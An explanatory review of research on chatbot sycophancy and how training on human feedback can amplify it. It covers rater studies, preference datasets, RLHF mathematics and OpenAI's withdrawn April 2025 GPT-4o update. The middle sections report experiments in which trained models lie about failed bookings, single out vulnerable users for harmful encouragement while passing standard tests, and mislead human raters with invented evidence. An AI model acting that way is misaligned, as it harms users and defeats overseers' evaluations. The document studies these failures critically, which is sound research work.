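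| Outcome | Imagined dispute, varied tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, answer labeled AI or human (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
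| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Cheng and colleagues found that approving answers raised ratings of quality by 9% to 15%, trust by 6% to 9% and willingness to return by 13%. Every effect was smallest in the live chats, the setting closest to ordinary use. Whether an answer had a warm or neutral tone, or was labelled as written by a human, made no detectable difference to how far it changed people's judgment of the dispute. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants apologized or admitted fault after a disapproving answer, compared with 50% after an approving one.

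Participants often described the approving chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Telling raters to reward honesty may therefore not fix the problem, because people who sincerely try to do so may still pick the answer that takes their side.

The main weakness of the experiments is that they had no neutral answer. One group was told they were right and the other that they were wrong, so people may have been marking down criticism as much as rewarding approval. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral condition, but found that people often took neutral answers as mild approval. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some of the approval that participants liked may have been deserved.

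### Approval against neutrality

The closest thing to a published reply is a follow-up by a team that includes Cheng and Lee, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). It compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment, in which 1,099 people discussed conflict scenarios, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. The *Science* paper measured different outcomes, so these results don't contradict it, but they suggest that part of the earlier effect may have come from the disapproving answers, which could have pushed people towards apologizing.

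People still preferred the sycophantic chatbot when they could choose a neutral one. In another of the experiments, 500 people each described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three unlabeled chatbots: one sycophantic, one neutral, and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected if people had no preference. The reported test statistic implies that the other two got about 25% and 20%.

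When people explained their choice, those who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to say that it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging chatbot to say that it was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice the most objective. In a separate experiment, 391 people rated the sycophantic chatbot well above the neutral one for emotional support and for making them feel valued, but about the same for practical information.

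So the same users could pick different winners depending on whether a company asks which answer was most useful or which chatbot they want to keep talking to. In the *Science* experiments, people did rate answers that agreed with them as higher in quality, but the alternative was an answer telling them they were wrong.

The preference also lasted through the longest of these experiments, in which people talked to one chatbot every other day for three weeks about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering or had taken a questionable step, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. People consistently rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful than the neutral one, and their sense that it understood them grew. By the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of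 7), a difference that ratings collected after each conversation would not have shown.

The researchers had one model write the neutral chatbot's replies, then used a second pass to remove any validating language. Text edited this way could easily read as cold, so some of the preference for the sycophantic chatbot may be a preference for ordinary friendliness.

### Was the user right?

None of these experiments shows how often people choose the answer that agrees with them in the large sets of comparisons that companies train on, or whether they choose it when they shouldn't. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study, examined three such sets: HH-RLHF, votes from Arena, and Community Alignment, which collects judgments from people in five countries.

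A language model read each conversation and decided whether the user's claims were valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or impossible to verify. It then placed each answer on a scale of agreeability from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). In a check on 299 examples, its verdicts on whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time. The main measure is a margin:

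margin = share of pairs where the preferred answer was more agreeable − share where it was less agreeable

| Data | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Margin | Both equally agreeable | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 69.8% | 32,891 |

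People preferred answers that agreed with them in the first two sets, but showed almost no such preference in the third. In all three, the most common result was that both answers agreed with the person equally, so something else decided the choice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that an earlier analysis of four preference datasets, by Cheng and colleagues, also found a small preference for the more sycophantic answers.

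Splitting the pairs by the user's claim produces a much less even picture.

| Claim in the user's message | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
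| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

For valid claims, the margins are positive in every set, as they should be. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is often concentrated where agreement is appropriate, and that this weakens the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

That conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than it fits Arena. The largest margin in the table, +23.4, is for Arena voters whose moral claims were invalid, which is where agreement does the most harm. The researchers report margins only for groups of more than 100 pairs, so some groups could be small. If the Arena group had barely 100 pairs, its margin of error would be about 13 points. The true value could then be no higher than the margin for valid factual claims, but it would still be well above zero.

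Across all claims, the rate of inappropriate agreement, their stricter measure, was only slightly higher in preferred answers than in rejected ones in HH-RLHF and Arena, and almost the same in Community Alignment. Invalid moral claims can't have been common enough to change the total much.

### Why the three sets differ

Arena and Community Alignment are about 26 points apart on invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this is because Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment asked different people to do different things. Arena's voters are real users who pick whichever answer they like. The HH-RLHF workers had to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Community Alignment recruited people across several countries to study how their values differ, which may have encouraged them to think about what a good answer would be for others.

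Suppose somebody tells a chatbot that they were right to read their partner's messages. On Arena, the voter is usually the person who read the messages, and one of the two answers may tell them that they did something wrong. A hired worker who pretends to have written the same prompt has no conduct of their own to defend. This would also explain why real users seem to want agreement more as their claims become more consequential, while people playing the part of a user seem to want it less. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the margin rises from 7.8 to 16.3 points on Arena but falls from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

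The explanation is plausible but untested. A proper test would have all three kinds of rater judge the same pairs of answers, some with the Arena instructions and others with the Community Alignment instructions. Without such a test, at least three other differences between the sets could explain the result.

The first is that Community Alignment's answers were more alike. Only 30% of its pairs differed in agreeability, which limits the margin whatever people prefer. Among the pairs that did differ, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena (28.4 out of 48.2 in Arena) and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. If Community Alignment's raters had chosen the more agreeable answer in these pairs as often as Arena's did, the margin would have been about 5 points instead of 1.5. Similar answers therefore account for roughly half of the gap between the two sets, and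 the rest must come from the raters, the instructions or the topics.

Arena also usually pairs answers from two different models. If better models happen to be more agreeable, voters could favor agreeable answers without caring about agreement. A dislike of refusals could also explain some of the apparent preference for agreement. Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's mark more than any other fault, and a refusal will rarely count as agreeing with the user.

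The preference for validating answers was stronger in comparisons where the user had signaled little openness to disagreement. An average over all users hides this difference, and these users' votes count the same as anyone else's.

### Thumbs ratings before and after people act

In the comparisons so far, people gave their verdict on the spot. An answer about a quarrel or an illness may look different a week later. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found some evidence of this in thumbs ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. (The lead researcher also led the 2023 study of HH-RLHF.)

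They looked for conversations that could weaken a user's judgment in any of three ways. The chatbot might confirm a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory. It might make moral judgments that the user adopts, for example by declaring a partner "toxic". Or it might take over a personal decision, typically by writing a message that the user then sends. A language model rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind. Only the first kind is mainly about agreement, because sycophantic validation was the most common way chatbots distorted users' beliefs. With the other two, users were mostly asking to be told what to think or do.

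Severe cases are rare. In about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, Anthropic found severe potential for users to form false beliefs in roughly 1 in 1,300, to adopt the model's moral judgments in 1 in 2,100, and to let the model make their decisions in 1 in 6,000.

To see what users thought of such conversations, the researchers examined 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. The table compares that baseline with ratings of conversations classified as moderate or severe. It also shows how ratings changed when the text contained signs that the user had adopted the belief or verdict or acted on the advice.

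| What the conversation could distort | Thumbs-up rate when the potential was moderate or severe | Thumbs-up rate when the user seemed to have adopted it or acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about facts | Above 79.8% | Above 79.8% |
| Moral verdicts | Above 79.8% | Well below 79.8% |
| Personal decisions | Above 79.8% | Well below 79.8% |

Some users who sent messages written by Claude came back to say they regretted it instantly, or that the message didn't sound like them. People who came to believe something false mostly went on believing it, so they had no reason to be unhappy with the chatbot. The second result is more worrying for anyone who relies on thumbs ratings, because delayed feedback can catch bad advice that backfires, but not a false belief that the user never discovers to be false.

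The drop in the thumbs-up rate after people acted is partly a result of the method. The researchers could identify these cases only from what users wrote in the same conversation, which was often an expression of regret. People who were happy after following the advice had less reason to come back and say so. The true thumbs-up rate among everyone who acted is therefore probably higher than the rate the researchers found.

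The baseline also doesn't account for timing. Ratings of Claude rose from 72.8% positive in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and conversations with the potential to distort became more common over the same months. The flagged conversations therefore come disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall. The average from June to October 2025 was about 83%, so up to 3 points of any lead over the 79.8% baseline could be due to timing. Comparing each conversation with others from the same month would settle this.

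Sharma and colleagues add that they don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Users also choose whether to rate a conversation, and Anthropic thinks the ratings over-represent conversations that went notably well or badly. Still, the ratings are fairly strong evidence that users don't generally notice these conversations and mark them down.

### How strong the preference is, and when it appears

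In ordinary conversations, people favor the more agreeable answer about as often as the more accurate one. In Arena's data, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time when the two answers differed in agreeableness. In the analysis by Fradkin and colleagues, the more accurate answer won 58% of the time. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the two studies counted ties differently and used different battles. Neither figure is adjusted for other features that tend to accompany agreeable or accurate answers. In the 2023 study of HH-RLHF, which held other features equal, matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points.

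The preference is much stronger when people ask for advice about their own lives and one of the answers clearly takes their side. If the 500 people who tried three chatbots had chosen between only two, in the same proportions, the sycophantic one would have won 69% to 73% of the time. On Arena's scale this is a lead of about 135 to 170 points, compared with about 60 for the average Arena pair that differs in agreeability. However, the experimenters designed their chatbots to differ, and two commercial models will rarely differ this much.

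The preference for agreement is weakest when the rater has no stake in the matter and the alternative is a well-explained correction. Sharma's crowd workers usually chose such corrections in 2023, and Community Alignment's raters showed almost no overall preference for agreement. Users rating their own conversations, by contrast, have a stake in the answer, often can't check it, and usually rate it before they have acted on it. Most thumbs ratings and Arena votes come from such users.

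## How can training on feedback amplify a small preference for agreement?

Suppose raters compare corrections of a user's false claim with answers that endorse it, and pick the endorsement 55% of the time. A model trained on their choices could end up endorsing far more or far less than 55% of false claims, depending on how often it agreed to begin with and how strongly the training pushes it towards high-scoring answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia worked out the mathematics in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026).

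### How training reweights a model's answers

Before RLHF, a model could give many different answers to the same prompt, each with some probability. RLHF changes those probabilities to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The number β sets the optimization pressure, which is how strongly training pushes the model towards highly rewarded answers. A larger β makes it cheaper to move away from the starting model. The exact solution is a known formula:

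new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here exp(x) means e^x, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward.

Take a model that agrees with a certain false claim in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the other 70%. Agreement earns 0.2 more reward than correction, so we can set the rewards at 0.2 and 0. At β = 5, the weight on agreement is exp(5 × 0.2), or 2.72, and the weight on correction is exp(0), or 1:

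agreement: 0.30 × 2.72 = 0.82

correction: 0.70 × 1 = 0.70

new share of agreement: 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.70) = 54%

The table gives the result for other starting points and pressures, always with the same reward gap of 0.2.

| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 30% | 34% | 54% | 76% | 96% |

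A model that rarely agrees with the claim at the start still rarely agrees with it after training under mild pressure. At β = 5, its rate of agreement rises from 1% to only 2.7%, although it is then wrong nearly three times as often. Under strong pressure, a low starting rate isn't enough to keep agreement low.

The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, because only the product of β and the reward gap matters. If a developer doubled every reward, β = 5 would have the effect that β = 10 has here. The table illustrates the mechanism and doesn't predict how any real chatbot will behave.

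### When agreement grows

The first theorem of Shapira and colleagues covers any behavior that someone can score in an answer. Call the score g. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the answer endorses the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Then

average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, exp(β × reward)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the starting model's answers, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Training therefore makes a behavior more common exactly when the answers that show it tend to have more exponential weight. The same equation would apply to other behaviors, such as writing long answers or using emoji.

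For a behavior that an answer either shows or doesn't, the change becomes

change = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of agreeing answers at the start, m₁ is the average weight of the agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average weight of the correcting ones. In the example at β = 5, this gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) / 1.52, or 0.24, which is the rise from 30% to 54%. The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when a model nearly always gives the same kind of answer, so a model that is sure of its facts changes little at first.

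When the pressure is weak, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and the condition for growth reduces to a comparison of two averages:

mean gap = average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers

If the mean gap is positive, a little training increases agreement. If it is negative, a little training reduces it.

Under strong training pressure, average rewards can be a poor guide to the result, because a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others. Suppose every correction now scores 0.2, while 99 in 100 agreeing answers score 0 and one in 100, which is brilliantly argued, scores 1. Corrections have a much higher average reward (0.2 against 0.01), and at β = 5 training lowers agreement slightly, from 30% to 28%. But at β = 10 each brilliantly argued answer has a weight of about 22,000, against about 7 for a correction, and agreement rises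 to 93%. A developer who tested the reward only under light training would conclude that it discouraged sycophancy.

### From raters' choices to a reward gap

The reward gap has to come from somewhere, and in RLHF it comes from comparisons. Two agreeing answers compared with each other can't reveal whether raters prefer agreement to correction. Shapira and colleagues therefore look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. If P is the chance that raters prefer the agreeing answer in such a pair, their measure of bias is

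B = average over mixed pairs of log(P / (1 − P))

If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the developer has unlimited data, B equals the mean gap. With a gap of 0.2, as in the example, raters choose the agreeing answer only 55% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures imply a stronger preference on Arena, 59%, although that figure includes many users who were right.

B averages log-odds, so a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins and make B negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09. The reward model will therefore score agreement lower on average, and light training will reduce agreement.

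Real preferences rarely fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The researchers prove that the mean gap stays positive as long as B is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. This condition is strict. If all the chances lie between 10% and 90%, a B of 0.2 guarantees a positive gap only when the reward model's average error is less than 1.8 percentage points. With larger errors, the gap could be positive or negative.

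The bias is towards whatever the user believes, so it can be present for prompts on both sides of an issue. Collecting equal numbers of prompts from left-wing and right-wing users, for example, wouldn't remove it.

Raters might favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they hold the same false belief as the user. If shared false beliefs explain much of the bias, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as on Arena and in thumbs ratings. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture.

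### Picking the best of several answers

A developer can also put pressure on answers without any training. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to a prompt and the software keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Let U be the share of the model's possible answers that score no higher than a given one. Selection multiplies that answer's probability by

N × U^(N − 1)

With N = 16, the best answer becomes 16 times as likely, one at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.3 times as likely, and a middling one is almost never selected. As in training, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average weight than correcting ones.

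Picking the best of several answers depends only on the order of their scores, so the effect depends heavily on how much answers vary in other ways. If every agreeing answer scored 0.2 and every correction scored 0, picking the best of 16 would raise agreement from 30% to 99.7%, since an agreeing answer would be picked if the 16 included even one. If the scores within each group instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, with the averages still 0.2 apart, the best of 16 would agree about 38% of the time and the best of 1,000 about 45%. Training at β = 5 would still produce 54%, because it pushes scores higher than picking from 1,000 answers usually can.

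### A penalty that cancels the rise

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false claims. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses one:

penalty = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

In the example at β = 5, the penalty is (1/5) × log(2.72 / 1), or 0.2. This cancels the reward gap, so both kinds of answer get the same weight and agreement stays at 30%. For the rare brilliant answers, the penalty would be zero at β = 5 and 0.34 at β = 10. The right penalty therefore depends on how hard the developer intends to train.

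Of the models that agree no more often than the starting model, this one is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, so it keeps as much as possible of what it learned from the reward model about everything else. It is no less sycophantic than the starting model, so the 30% remains.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the researchers also describe a single penalty for all prompts with false claims. This keeps agreement steady on average, but agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

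The penalty requires software that can detect both agreement and false claims. If the software detected only agreement, the penalty would also apply when a model agreed with users who were right. But a developer who could reliably detect false claims could reward correct answers instead, so the method is less useful than it appears from the formula. Agreement is also hard to detect, because an answer can endorse a claim by leaving something out, and training may teach a model to endorse claims in ways the detector misses. The researchers proved their result but didn't train a model with the penalty. They cite an earlier study in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

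### Do real reward models have the gap?

To check how common the gap is, Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which the user either adds a wrong guess to a factual question or challenges the model's correct answer to one. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

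On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with an error had a higher average score than answers that corrected it. The rate was similar for all three reward models, though the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

They then applied best-of-N selection to answers from another model. More selection increased agreement on the prompts with a positive gap and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The test is limited because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winning answers. It shows that the gap carries over from one model's answers to another's, but not that biased raters caused it. The researchers also compared a single public model before and after RLHF and found more sycophancy after.

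The two sets of instructions may have changed more than agreement. An answer written to support the user could also be warmer or more assertive, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone. Some of the prompts are also poor tests of truth, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favorite color and guesses blue.

The theory leaves out much of real training because it assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that reaches the exact optimum on each prompt separately. The formulas don't cover how habits spread between prompts. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit of agreeing learned from questions about relationships could spread to questions about medicine, and so could a habit of correcting people.

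### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In each round, the model being trained talked to a batch of simulated users, and the researchers then trained it to imitate the best-rated conversations and avoid the worst-rated ones. The next round started from the resulting model.

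They chose four settings in which they expected trouble. In most of them the starting model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, behaved well almost all the time.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a harmful wish, such as to use drugs | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | Not mentioning that the booking system had failed | To claim the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
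| Advice on trying something risky | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Sharing the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. This is consistent with the reweighting formula, even though the starting model rarely misbehaved. If each round starts where the last one ended, the weights multiply. A behavior that begins at 1% reaches 60% after five rounds if each round multiplies its weight relative to the alternatives by 2.72.

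In the therapy setting, the researchers then had most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and to behave properly with everyone else. It could identify these users from background notes that described them as gullible or dependent. The researchers report that the model could also target them without such an explicit hint.

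The theory explains why the other 98% of users offer so little protection. Training reweights the answers to each prompt separately, and the prompt includes whatever the model knows about the user. Suppose a model starts by giving harmful encouragement 30% of the time. Encouragement earns 0.2 more reward than the alternative from the 2% of users who are vulnerable, and 0.2 less from the rest. At β = 10, harmful answers rise to 76% for the vulnerable users and fall to 5% for the others. The overall rate falls from 30% to 7%, so anyone looking at the average would think the training had worked.

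Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the problem, because the trained models scored no worse on them than the original model. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the differences in scores disappeared.

In one of two attempted remedies, Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe behavior from existing datasets, including HH-RLHF, into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have been falsely reassured.

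The other remedy was to use a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the model still learned harmful behavior from borderline conversations it missed.

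All the users in these experiments were simulated. The researchers say that real trials would have been costly and possibly unethical, and they concede that the advice setting, where a risky choice reliably turns out well, is unrealistic. The simulated users also rate every conversation by the same rules. Real users rate when they feel like it and change their minds, so a signal from 2% of them would be much fainter, and a company would normally combine it with other signals. The experiments are good evidence that a model can find and exploit a small group of users if their feedback is consistent, but they don't show how many real users give such feedback or how much of it a model would need.

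### Training that misled human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs, then asked people whether the output was correct. The 35 people judging the answers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The ten students judging the programs had ten minutes per program and could run the code.

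The researchers used two reward models for the reading questions, one trained on Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of arguments about such passages. They rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its task, which imitated how the students checked code.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
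|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes, reading questions | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Judgments of arguments, reading questions | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Two easy tests, programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. People approved of the output more often because its errors were harder to spot. The model invented quotations and statistics that sounded more plausible than before, and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. Its programs became harder to read but passed the few tests that the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so the higher approval did not come from raters getting lazier.

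Wen and colleagues presented this as an accidental result of ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and disagreed. Carroll had co-led the study of simulated users, so Carroll already considered the danger real.

They found that the software had cut each passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to about 480. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward couldn't have distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Training could only improve how convincing the argument sounded. The trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, to about 98% of questions.

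Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the Arena-style reward, using a newer model, Llama 3.1, and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounts for most of the difference. The rerun is also decent evidence that a reward based on general human preferences can favor correct answers when the reward model can check them.

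Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the text out deliberately, since real raters can't read a long document for every answer. That fairly describes many raters, but their paper hadn't mentioned it, and it doesn't explain why the model should also be unable to read the passage.

The rerun covered one of the three setups and didn't include human raters. In the programming task the cuts were milder, affecting about a third of the problems, so that result may be more reliable. Even the repaired model gave wrong answers 28% of the time. Those answers could still be more convincing than the wrong answers it gave before training, but only a new study with people could establish whether they are.

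*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of missing text. It tests a shopping assistant, based on Llama-3-8B, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The customer wants a certain feature but can see only the price, while the assistant has the product's details. The table shows how often the assistant said that the cheapest product had the feature.

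| What the assistant's information said about the feature | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the last row, the assistant had access to the right answer but usually gave the wrong one. Liang and colleagues also used the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice options to estimate which answers it represented as true. They concluded that training had mostly preserved this information but had made the model's statements to the customer match it less closely. The assistant was telling people what they hoped to hear, though this isn't quite sycophancy because it wasn't endorsing a belief the customer had stated. As in the booking experiment, the customer couldn't check the answer before giving feedback.

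Newer models can learn the same kind of behavior. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded two Qwen3 models for changing a simulated listener's beliefs. Over 100 training steps, the number of made-up claims in a game based on court cases rose from about one to more than six when the listener was stubborn. The listener's character mattered here too. By the end of training, the model used false information in 73% of games with a neutral listener and in nearly all games with a stubborn one. These numbers don't carry over to thumbs ratings, because rewarding persuasion directly creates a stronger incentive to mislead than rewarding approval does.

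## What happened when companies trained chatbots on user reactions?

In April 2025 OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people too much. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

### The April update

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

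Besides paying compliments, the model validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a milder example in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

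OpenAI tests many small changes separately and then combines them into an update. This update changed how the model used feedback, its memory of the user and the freshness of its data, among other things. The feedback change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to OpenAI's existing rewards. The company believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

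An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately could do this. Suppose a flattering answer gets 0.05 less total reward than a candid one, so training discourages flattery. The thumbs reward then adds 0.03 to the flattering answer's total, and another change adds a further 0.03. Either change alone leaves the candid answer 0.02 ahead, but together they put the flattering answer 0.01 ahead, and training starts to favor it. With enough optimization pressure, even a lead this small can make the model flatter users habitually.

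### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. The results of its other tests of the model's behavior generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, whereas a sycophantic model can harm people who use it in good faith.

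The A/B tests also looked good. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had made many versions of the update and tried a handful of them on live users. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back the next day. User approval was therefore both a reward in HH's training and a reason to choose it over the other candidates.

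An average over all users also hides harm to a few of them. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. A test on 10,000 people would include about seven such users, too few to change the average noticeably even if the new model badly harmed all of them.

OpenAI has experts on its staff talk to each new model before launch, and some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users liked it, and later said that decision was wrong.

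Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about the model's tone and style. But three employees told The New York Times that, before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became part of the formal test results.

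It's less clear why an update that did well in A/B tests provoked so many complaints. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". That fits thumbs ratings, which people usually give straight after reading an answer, but not the finding that HH's users came back more often. A company that used return visits instead of thumbs ratings would still have chosen HH.

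Another possibility is that most users never disliked the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's most vocal users hated it, but a few thousand people posting absurd screenshots can embarrass a company while everybody else is content. The thumbs ratings from when the update was live would help settle this, but OpenAI didn't include them in either explanation.

### What OpenAI knows and what it suspects

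OpenAI knows firsthand what it changed, which tests it ran and why it launched, but its explanation of what made the model sycophantic is much more tentative.

| Claim | OpenAI's support for it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | Direct knowledge |
| A/B results were positive, and no launch test measured sycophancy | Direct knowledge |
| Several changes together caused the problem | An "early assessment" that each "may have played a part" |
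| The changes weakened the primary reward signal | "We believe" |
| User feedback amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Memory made sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

Researchers usually test such an explanation with an ablation, which means retraining the model with one change left out. If HH retrained without the thumbs reward were no more sycophantic than its predecessor, that would show the reward was necessary for the problem. OpenAI has published no ablation of the update and hasn't revealed how much weight the thumbs reward had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from inside OpenAI, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, but they don't describe the evidence for it.

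The explanation is harder to accept as complete because of the version OpenAI restored, a late-March update known internally as GG. It was one of the "last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained were too sycophantic. OpenAI chose GG to keep the March gains in math, science and coding. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't have made GG sycophantic. However, OpenAI's first explanation describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it trains its models, so GG's training may also have used them in some form.

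Outsiders can't easily check any of this because OpenAI never released a permanent, dated copy of the later GPT-4o. The newest fixed copy is from November 2024, as Wu (2026) points out in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Software developers could use the version then running in ChatGPT, but only until 17 February 2026.

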